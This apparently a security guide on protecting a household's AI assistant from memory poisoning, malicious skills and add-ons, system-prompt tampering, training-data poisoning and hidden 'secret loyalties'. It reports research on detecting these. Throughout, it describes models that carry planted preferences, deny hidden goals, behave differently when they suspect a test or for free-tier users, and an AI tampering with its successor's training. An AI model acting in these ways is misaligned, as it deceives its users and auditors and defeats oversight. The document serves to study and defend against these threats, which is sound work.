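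These tests cover false confirmations. A trusted source that originally supplies the false value is more dangerous, because the gate then finds no untrusted memory at step 2 and allows the payment without counting anything. A thief signed in as one of the couple could tell the assistant that Hillside has changed banks, and the false number would get a user's label. A summary button could also give a false number that label.

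Ordinary apps can cause this too. Suppose the assistant copies 4471 from the email into the couple's contacts, then looks up Hillside there in June. The rule for tools depends only on the input to a single call, which in June is just the name "Hillside". If the contacts app is on the approved list, the number seems to come back as trusted. The simplest precaution is to exclude from that list any app the assistant can write to.

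### A separate memory for security

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, a defence against attacks made up of steps that each look harmless. ShadowMem keeps a second memory that the assistant doesn't see. Before each action, a small model updates this memory with what matters for security, such as the user's original request and any suspicious text so far, then checks the action against it. The researchers trained the model to keep early details that might matter several steps later.

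When the attacker was the user, ShadowMem cut the success rate of multi-step attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and 94.4% of ordinary tasks still went through. It used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. Against hostile text spread over several web pages or messages, it cut the success rate from over 90% to zero on three models.

The researchers also let attackers read the shadow memory and the reasons for each refusal. Attacks through outside text still failed, but attacks by the user succeeded 25% of the time. In one successful attack, the user's request included an innocent explanation for everything the shadow memory was about to record, and ShadowMem had no outside facts to check that explanation against. A claim that a roofer has changed banks is hard to check for the same reason.

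ShadowMem could help the couple if a thief signs in and leads the assistant through a series of harmless-looking requests. It has not been shown to protect against a note planted months ago, because Wang and colleagues left memory poisoning out of scope and their longest test ran for 24 turns.

### Advice that needs no authorisation

TMA-NM protects only the assistant's actions. An untrusted memory can still influence what the assistant tells the user, although the assistant is supposed to show where the memory came from. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, and treats them as out of scope.

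This leaves this household's top-ranked risk largely in place. If a planted note says that the couple prefer a certain insurer, the gate will stop the assistant from buying a policy because of that note. But the assistant can still recommend the insurer, and the couple may agree and approve the payment. Their approval is genuine and names the right company and amount, so the gate allows the payment. Their message accepting the insurer is then stored in memory, labelled as coming from a user, and next year's recommendation is supported by a trusted memory.

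## Verifying the model, instructions and add-ons the assistant loads

The defences for memory depend on the assistant's own software being sound. If an attacker replaces the program that labels memories, the replacement can label anything as trusted. The assistant's add-ons, standing instructions and model each reach the household through a supply chain, the people and systems that make, change and deliver them. Strangers write the add-ons, the provider's staff can edit the instructions in minutes, and the model is trained for months on more text than anyone could read.

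### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes program code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026, anyone who had an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill there. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's authority from the assistant's own. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the assistant is signed in to.

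The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. These skills looked professional, but their "Prerequisites" section told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and other private data. Twenty-nine of the 341 had names close to that of ClawHub's own software, and 17 posed as connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, which a household might well want. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

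Other counts vary widely:

- Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.
- Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of them.
- *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand in an old copy of ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review everything their software had flagged.
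- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills.
- Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, give the marketplace's own automated verdicts for 31 May: 206 malicious skills out of 67,453, or 0.3%.

The marketplace grew and removed some bad skills during this period, but the counts also depend on the method. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed the duplicates, which left 193, and judged 148 of those clearly malicious. It also rechecked the 157 and agreed on only 95.

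Most of the 703 skills were ordinary malware packaged as skills, but a few changed the assistant itself. One hooked into the routines that the assistant runs automatically in each session. Two others used a script to rewrite the assistant's standing instructions and redefine its purpose. Deleting such a skill would leave the rewritten instructions in place.

### What scanners catch

ClawHub now scans the skills it lists. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, compared three of its scanners and found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which runs files through about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 73% of the skills ClawHub finally judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and permissions, flagged 7% of those malicious skills but 75% of the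 skills ClawHub judged merely suspicious.

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best one overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's rule-based scanner flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

Even the best detector would produce mostly false alarms in daily use, because malicious skills are rare. If about 0.3% of skills are malicious, 10,000 skills include about 31 malicious ones. The detector would flag 28 of those along with about 630 harmless skills, so about one warning in 23 would be right. This is a rough estimate, since the 0.3% comes from an automated review.

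SkillSpector warns far more often, advising against installing 45.8% of the roughly 84,500 ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues found its reports. Across all the detectors, false alarms occurred most often because a skill used passwords or local files for a legitimate purpose. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it.

Marketplaces that claim to run security checks on their skills still list malicious ones. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven marketplaces, including 262 in three that make this claim.

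### Add-ons that turn bad after an update

An add-on can be harmless when the user installs it and become malicious later. The best-known case is postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had never published one like it on npm, the public software library where users found it.

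Koi estimated that 300 organisations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It presented these figures as guesses, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the bad version to 17 September 2025 and gives about 1,640 downloads in total before the package's removal, so the true number of victims may have been much smaller. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

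In the summer of 2026, attackers used the same approach on skills.sh, another skill marketplace. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes how they copied real skills under similar names, waited while people installed them, then added instructions to collect passwords and access keys. The displayed install counts added up to more than 1.7 million, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, though this counts downloads rather than victims. The skills appeared on the site's trending list in July and were still there on 1 August. The ClawHavoc attackers had also inflated their download counts and ratings, so popularity is poor evidence that a skill is safe.

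In a third case, someone published three malicious versions of the OpenClaw plug-in for MemOS, a memory system for assistants, as reported in SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*. The malware ran when OpenClaw started and again whenever the assistant recalled a memory. It stole passwords and access keys and exposed the user's requests to the attacker. The versions came from an account that had published genuine releases, but they had not gone through the project's normal build process, which suggests that someone had taken over the account.

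### What vetting, pinning and isolation would have stopped

Vetting means checking an add-on before installing it. Pinning means staying on one exact version until the owner chooses another. Isolation means running the add-on so that it can reach only the files and internet addresses it needs. The table gives a judgement of how each would have worked in these cases.

| Case | Vetting | Pinning | Isolation |
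|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Probably. The demand for an extra program was in plain view. | No. The skills were malicious from the start. | No, if the user installed the extra program outside the compartment. |
| postmark-mcp | Only by asking whether Postmark had published it. | Yes, on version 1.0.15 or earlier. | No. The copies left through the mail service that the add-on had to use. |
| skills.sh copies | Only by noticing the imitation names. | Yes, on a version from before the change. | Mostly, if passwords and keys were out of reach. |
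| MemOS plug-in | No. The project was genuine. | Yes, on version 0.1.20. | Mostly, if the plug-in could contact only approved addresses. |

Pinning works best against bad updates, but it also blocks good ones, including security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes promptly and wait a few weeks before accepting anything else, so others have time to find problems.

None of these measures works well against the add-on that worries this household most, the insurance comparison tool whose new owner hides cheaper quotes. Scanners have nothing to flag because the tool steals no passwords and contacts no strange addresses. Pinning may not help either, because the tool probably gets its quotes from its developer's server, where the owner can change the results without releasing a new version. An earlier study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which Koc and colleagues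 cite, found that developers could change what ran on their servers after Amazon had approved the skill. The couple's best check is still to search for quotes by hand.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok provides the clearest public examples of staff tampering with standing instructions. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed it.

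On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's existing review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

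Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions had a different cause. According to xAI, when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. xAI responded by changing the system prompt. If this account is right, someone checking Grok's instructions for tampering would have found none.

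Three controls can protect standing instructions:

- **Two-person approval.** One person proposes a change and another has to approve it before it takes effect. The servers should enforce this by rejecting any prompt without both approvals, because a rule that staff can skip will fail as it did at xAI in May. It also fails if the two people collude, or if a senior manager orders both to agree.
- **Published prompts.** Outsiders can read each version and see what changed. This works only if the published text is the text the assistant is using, and other software can add to it. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the prompt reached the model.
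- **Change logs.** A log records who changed what, when and with whose approval. Staff who know that it can identify them may be less willing to try a bad change. The log should be somewhere its users can't edit it.

Because an assistant run at home, such as OpenClaw, can rewrite its own instructions, the owner should keep a dated copy of them elsewhere and compare it with the current version after installing each add-on. A few pages of instructions are much easier to check than several thousand memories.

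### How training data can plant behaviour

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model through data poisoning, which means inserting harmful material into the training data. The model learns by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting its weights after each error. For example, if a few documents always follow a rare phrase with the same odd continuation, the model can learn to link the two. Other documents don't contain the phrase, so training on them doesn't teach the model to unlearn the link, and its behaviour elsewhere hardly changes.

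Until 2025, many researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size. The documents planted only a simple behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Even the largest model tested was much smaller than those behind today's leading assistants.

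Later work has made the problem look harder. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, June 2026), a report on protecting models from hidden changes, describes two results. In one, called Phantom Transfer, a judge model given an exact description of how the attack worked still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. In the other, models learned a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising, although neither appeared in the training data. The report also cites a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

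Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document figure to estimate how good a filter would have to be. At about 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents come to roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much for the same amount to get through:

287,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens

This is about 250,000 documents, but only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that a very large model might train on. If the filter caught 99%, 25,000 documents would be enough. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than those tested, and that the filter never discards harmless text. If it discarded just 1% of that text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of useful data.

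Planting a loyalty to an insurer would probably take more than 250 documents. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the model would have to learn who the beneficiary is and what helps them in many different situations. This argument is weaker for simple favouritism. Phantom Transfer's poisoned data made models favour the United Kingdom even after the researchers had removed every explicit reference to the country. A general liking for a company might be enough to slant insurance advice, without the planning that a full secret loyalty involves.

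Poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1. Users could then get around the model's safety rules.

### Who might do it, and how a provider can guard against it

*AI Integrity* considers four kinds of attacker. It rates foreign states the most likely and rates insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. The fourth is an AI system with goals of its own, which might tamper with the training of its successor. The report excludes criminals who want money because theft and ransomware pay better for less work. That reasoning is less convincing for companies that want AI to recommend them. The summary buttons show that ordinary companies will try to influence assistants when it costs little, and seeding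 the web with text also costs little.

An outsider can poison the public text used in pre-training, the first and longest stage, but can't be sure that it will get past the filters or have the intended effect. The later stages mostly use private data, so an attacker usually needs inside access. If the developer trains on user feedback, though, outsiders could still have some influence by giving slanted answers a "thumbs up". An insider can also study the filters before poisoning the data, or could replace the finished model instead.

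The safeguards that Banerjee and Aarne propose for a developer include these:

- Store training data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and record where each item came from and every change made to it.
- Require several people to approve changes to the data, the filters or the model in use.
- Plant known bad samples from time to time. If the filters miss them, someone may have tampered with the filters.
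- Divide knowledge of the filters between teams, so that no single insider knows how to get past all of them. This slows the work, and the few people who do see the whole system gain power.
- Keep a record of each saved version of the model, and check regularly that the version serving users is the approved one.

The report warns that executives need particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access. It also says that defences in this area are underdeveloped. Checking a model during training is especially difficult because its weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version to compare them with.

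*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* is more hopeful. It argues that anyone who wants to plant a loyalty, including the developer's own staff, has to tamper with the training process from outside it, for example by altering data, feedback or weights. To do this, they must go through an interface that the defenders control. The defenders can make that harder, and an attacker who succeeds leaves evidence in the data, the logs or the weights. An accidental bias leaves no such evidence because nobody tampered with the training. In one experiment, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had planted it.

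The argument is sound but limited, because a trace is useful only if someone keeps it and can recognise it. Poisoned web pages leave a trace, but it may be only 250 documents among billions. An insider may be able to delete log entries. According to the article itself, attackers can learn which checks the defenders use and refine the attack until it passes. If the provider sells influence over the assistant, the people guarding the interface work for the attacker.

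### What a signature, a public log and attestation prove

These three tools depend on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one of a model's billions of weights, the hash changes completely. In practice, nobody can make a different file with the same hash.

**A cryptographic signature** shows who approved a file. The provider has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can have.

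1. The provider calculates the hash of the new model, add-on or set of instructions: h = H(file).
2. It uses the private key to produce a signature from the hash: s = Sign(private key, h).
3. The recipient calculates the hash again from the file that arrived.
4. The recipient's software checks s against that hash, using the public key. If the file has changed since step 2, the check fails.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The signer may not have had permission, the file may be unsafe, and other customers may have received a different one. If the developer of postmark-mcp had signed version 1.0.16, the signature would still have been valid. On ClawHub, signing was still only a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote.

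**A public log** lets people check that everyone sees the same list of releases. The provider adds each release's hash to a list that it can extend but not rewrite. Software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. Proving that one release is among a million takes only about 20 hashes from the log, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If independent observers compare the final hashes they receive, they will notice when the provider shows different lists to different people.

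The log helps against an attack aimed at one household. If the couple's app accepts only versions in the log, the provider can't quietly send them a special version, because that version would be in the log for anyone to examine. The app would still accept a harmful version that the provider logs openly.

**Hardware attestation** shows what a remote computer has loaded. The couple need it because the model runs on the provider's servers, where they can't inspect the model file.

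1. The couple's app sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. A security chip in the server has already calculated the hash of the software and model as they loaded.
3. The chip signs that hash, the random number and the key for the current connection, using a private key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The app checks the signature and looks up the hash in the public log.

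The random number proves that the answer isn't a recording. Including the connection key proves that the app is talking to the computer the chip describes. The couple still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a flaw in the chip. Attestation also covers only what the chip measures, so if the provider loads the system prompt later, someone could change the prompt without changing the hash.

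Without attestation, outsiders can only judge from a model's behaviour whether the provider has silently swapped it.

### A signed model can still be poisoned

Suppose an insurer's agency fills hundreds of websites with slanted text in January. The provider collects the text in March, trains a model on it over the summer and signs the model in September. The assistant favours the insurer even though the signature is valid, the log lists the model and the chip reports the right hash.

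All three tools protect a file only after it is signed. They can't catch an insider who poisons the training data in June, before the model is signed, just as they can't catch the agency. They do make an audit of the finished model more valuable, because a user can use them to confirm that the model answering today is the one the auditors tested.

### A checklist for accepting an update

The household can do most of these checks, although some depend on what the provider or publisher makes available.

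| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Find the add-on through the company's own website, and compare the exact name. | postmark-mcp used a real company's name, and other attackers relied on near-misspellings. |
| Ask whether the add-on has a new owner or publisher. | The new owner gets all the access that the couple gave the old one. |
| Unless the update fixes a security flaw, wait a few weeks. | Other users may find a problem first. |
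| Check the signature, and check that the release came from the project's normal build process. | The signature reveals changes made after signing. The build record may reveal a stolen publishing account, as it did with MemOS. |
| Read the list of permissions, and refuse any that the add-on doesn't need. | A tool that compares insurance quotes has no use for the inbox. |
| Refuse an update that asks for a separate program or a pasted command. | ClawHavoc worked this way, and such a program runs outside any isolation. |
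| Compare the standing instructions before and after. | Some malicious skills rewrite them, and deleting the skill doesn't restore the old text. |
| Keep the previous version and its settings. | The couple can go back if the new version misbehaves. |
| For a new model, ask whether the provider publishes its hash and lets outsiders confirm which model is running. | Otherwise an outside audit may describe a different model from the one the couple use. |
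| Ask who approved the new model or prompt, and whether one person could have released it alone. | A signature made by a single insider looks the same as one the whole company agreed to. |
| Ask what the provider did to test the model for hidden behaviour. | Poisoning before the signature passes every other check in this table. |

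## Testing a model for a hidden loyalty

A provider can test its model and still know little about it, because the strength of a test depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's answers, as a customer does. One who also has the training data can look for the material that planted a loyalty. An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model itself, including its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word.

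The couple can see only the assistant's answers. The companies behind the leading assistants keep the models' weights and training data private, so only those companies, or people they give access to, can run the stronger tests.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested different kinds of access in a blind auditing game, in which one side trained models with hidden objectives and the other tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that split a model's activations into recognisable features could recover the objectives. Those objectives were not tied to a particular beneficiary, so the game did not show how well the same methods would find a hidden loyalty.

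### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely it acts

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes two dimensions that help explain why some loyalties are much harder to test for than others. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* summarises the first, activation breadth, as running from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a model that continually judges whether the situation offers a chance to act. The second, action breadth, runs from one act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would help. The table applies both dimensions to a loyalty to an insurer.

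| Activation | Action | Example | The tester's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Fixed | When a user mentions one particular town, the model recommends one particular policy | Mentioning that town |
| Narrow | Free | When a customer is about to leave the insurer, the model finds a reason for them to stay | Creating that situation, then noticing that the reason is slanted |
| Broad | Fixed | The model lists the insurer first in every comparison | Very little, since counting ordinary answers would show it |
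| Broad | Free | The model looks for chances to help the insurer in any conversation | Seeing a pattern in acts that each look reasonable |

The more rarely a hidden loyalty activates, the longer a tester has to search for it. If the triggering condition comes up in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations at random has about a 10% chance of encountering it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

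Behaviour with little action breadth is easier for the tester to recognise, because a fixed act looks the same every time. When the model chooses its own acts, the tester has to compare many answers and ask who gained from them. That freedom may help a tester with white-box access, though, because the model has to keep track of what the beneficiary wants, and a simple link between a phrase and an answer may leave much less to find.

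### Questioning a model that has a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's models, which encouraged extreme acts on behalf of one politician, are close to the narrow end of the activation scale. The researchers built them from the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct. At every size, the loyalty showed in about 70% of conversations that met its condition. It showed in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked the required extreme views, and in at most 1% where the user supported a different politician. In everyday conversation, the models gave almost the same probabilities to each possible next word as the original Qwen models did.

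The researchers then audited the models with five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus who the beneficiary is | 0–17%, depending on the model and test |
| 5 | All of the above | Not comparable, since the auditor only has to confirm a known behaviour |

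These figures come from five static tests, which use prompts written in advance. In three, the auditor asked about the loyalty outright, wrote the opening of the model's answer, or wrote the opening of its private notes. In the other two, the auditor ran the model without its usual chat format and let it write the user's side of the conversation too. Each test produced 30 answers per model at each level.

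Knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing what activated the loyalty. The best result came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model outright, which exposed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17%). An auditor who already suspected that politician and read all 30 answers would therefore have found the loyalty, but an auditor without a suspect would have found nothing at any model size. The original models, which had not been trained to have the loyalty, produced no confirmed false alarms, so even one suspicious answer would have been worth following up.

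Petri, an open-source AI auditing agent that talks to a model over many turns and adapts to its replies, did no better. At the first four levels, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, a person who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest original model also seemed loyal in 70% of its conversations, because it went along with extreme requests.

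A fairer check is to change the beneficiary's name and see whether the behaviour changes. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 static tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The model seemed loyal to the real beneficiary in 18% of answers and to the others in 4–8%.

An auditor without a suspect could run this comparison for every plausible beneficiary and condition, but testing 200 companies under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest using a threat model to choose where to look. For home insurance, that might leave a dozen companies and a few obvious conditions, such as a user asking for a quote or making a claim.

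A commercial loyalty may be easier to find than these results suggest. A model that secretly supports a politician can behave normally until it meets a rare kind of user, but an insurer that wants sales needs the model to favour it with ordinary customers, and an auditor can easily pose as one. However, these are small research models whose loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. A better-funded attacker could use a more capable model and refine the loyalty to evade the auditor's tools.

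More capable models are also better at recognising a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator is looking for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them. But that study concerned ordinary misbehaviour, and someone planting a loyalty could make it stay inactive whenever the model suspects a test.

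### Screening the training data

An auditor with the training data can inspect it directly, without having to get the model to reveal anything. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones in three proportions, took 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. The table covers the conversations that got the top rating.

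| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Top rating | Of these, actually poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12–13 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are poisoned, fell by more than half, even though the number of harmless conversations wrongly flagged stayed at two. It fell mainly because weaker mixtures contained less poison to find. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 15 flagged conversations.

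Still, screening the training data worked better than questioning the model. Models trained on the diluted data showed their loyalty in 56–65% of suitable conversations, yet no static test of them produced more than one revealing answer out of 30, even when the auditors knew the beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger call data screening a primary line of defence and point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

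That is less practical when the poison is rarer. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is poisoned, and the screener catches 40% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, roughly as it did here. In a million conversations, it would flag 40 poisoned ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to group the flagged items, for example by the companies or people they favour, before reading them.

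The poisoned conversations also openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them relatively easy to flag. Text that subtly praises an insurer could go undetected, as the Phantom Transfer examples did.

### Comparing a model with its clean original

When the training text looks innocent, an auditor can compare the finished model with the one it came from. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that a model calculates for every possible next word before it chooses one. A model with a hidden preference for one brand may give the same answer as the original about gardening or tax, but its probabilities will be slightly different.

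The method makes that difference large enough to see:

1. The auditor takes 5,000 everyday prompts that need have nothing to do with the hidden preference.
2. The auditor attaches a cartridge to the clean original. A cartridge is a small block of adjustable numbers that acts like a few extra tokens at the start of every prompt. The original model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Training adjusts the cartridge until the original's probabilities match the suspect's as closely as possible.
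4. An ordinary auditing agent then questions the original with the cartridge attached.

Let π_S(·|x) be the suspect's probabilities for the next word after prompt x, and π_C(·|x) those of the original with its cartridge. Training minimises

L = average over prompts x of D_KL(π_S(·|x) ‖ π_C(·|x)),

where D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

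The cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so training favours the strongest, most consistent one, which in these experiments was the preference. The cartridge leaves out many scattered changes, including those that had kept the preference from showing in unrelated conversations. With the cartridge, the original model mentions the favoured brand far more readily than the suspect model did.

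Talaei and colleagues planted a liking for owls and a liking for Fanta in two small models. They ran Petri with instructions to look for preferences and counted the sessions in which it identified the right one.

| Model | Hidden preference | Found in the suspect | Found with the cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Owls | 12% | 40% |
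| Qwen3-4B | Fanta | 8% | 47% |

Sessions with the cartridge still missed the preference up to 60% of the time, depending on the model. A second auditing agent did worse than Petri on the Llama model but also improved with the cartridge, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

When the researchers made a larger change, adjusting the whole model instead of a cartridge, Petri detected the Fanta preference in only 47% of sessions and the owl preference in 17%. The adjusted model had learned the preference but had also learned to hide it. Detection was best with a cartridge equivalent to 16 tokens. An auditor won't know the best size in advance, so Talaei and colleagues suggest trying five sizes and using the strongest result. Trying five sizes also makes a false alarm on a clean model more likely, so the auditor should run the same procedure on models known to be clean.

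The preference stayed detectable after further training on an unrelated task. The researchers trained one of the owl models to do better at school mathematics, and Petri with the cartridge still found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions. This is useful because providers often keep training a model after the point where someone might have tampered with it.

The auditor needs both a clean original and the suspect's full output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. If an insurer's agency had slanted the web pages used in the earliest training, the original and the finished model might share the same preference, and comparing them would reveal little. Talaei and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well against backdoors and data poisoning, because these may change the model in a less concentrated way.

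### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach is to ask the model about a loyalty and look inside it for signs that its denial is a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect lies. The probes are small classifiers that take activations from six of the model's layers as input. The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false. Each label follows from the conversation or from well-known facts.

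A denial of a hidden goal is harder to judge, because the same words may be true from one model and false from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that denied their hidden goals. They asked each model about its real goal and about goals it did not have. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores when the model's next answer was "Yes" and when it was "No".

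They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest denial, so guessing would give 50%. Their most flexible probe reached between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on a model meant to underperform in mathematics. That model may not have believed it had this goal, since accuracy rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on this kind of task.

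One of the eight models closely matches the household's worry. It steered business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denied doing so, but it behaved normally for users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no such goal.

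An auditor using a free account would therefore have cleared this model, even with full access to its activations. The auditor also has to ask about the right goal, as in Lamerton and Roger's tests, because the probe assesses a specific denial and cannot identify a beneficiary that nobody has thought to ask about.

A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe on the hidden goals. It uses the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it was truthful. Its median accuracy over the eight models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. An auditor should probably try it first, because it needs no training data and no access to activations.

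Probes had a clearer advantage when the model worked as an agent with a hidden side task. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a separate AI that read only the agent's actions, when both were set to a 1% false-alarm rate. Some of the best results came from the largest models tested, which is encouraging for providers that want to monitor assistants in use as well as test them before release.

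Other tools turn activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have kept much of the information, but some of its statements may still be false.

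Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents that had the tool beat those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. This kind of tool could also point to a beneficiary that the auditor hadn't thought to ask about, which a probe for lies could not do. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which white-box tools did not help an AI auditor.

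*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, towards research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team changed direction partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so someone who reads only its answers and written reasoning may miss more.

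Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. These tools can give investigators a lead on what a model was thinking when it did something odd, but Lindsey's team, which builds them, does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What it means when a model fails a test

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a secret loyalty, and that a test catches 80% of these models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a loyalty and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a loyalty is

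80 ÷ (80 + 4,995) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

The chance is so low because clean models are so common, as with the add-on scanners. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how common secret loyalties are. If the rate were one in 20, the same test result would mean a 46% chance that the model has a secret loyalty.

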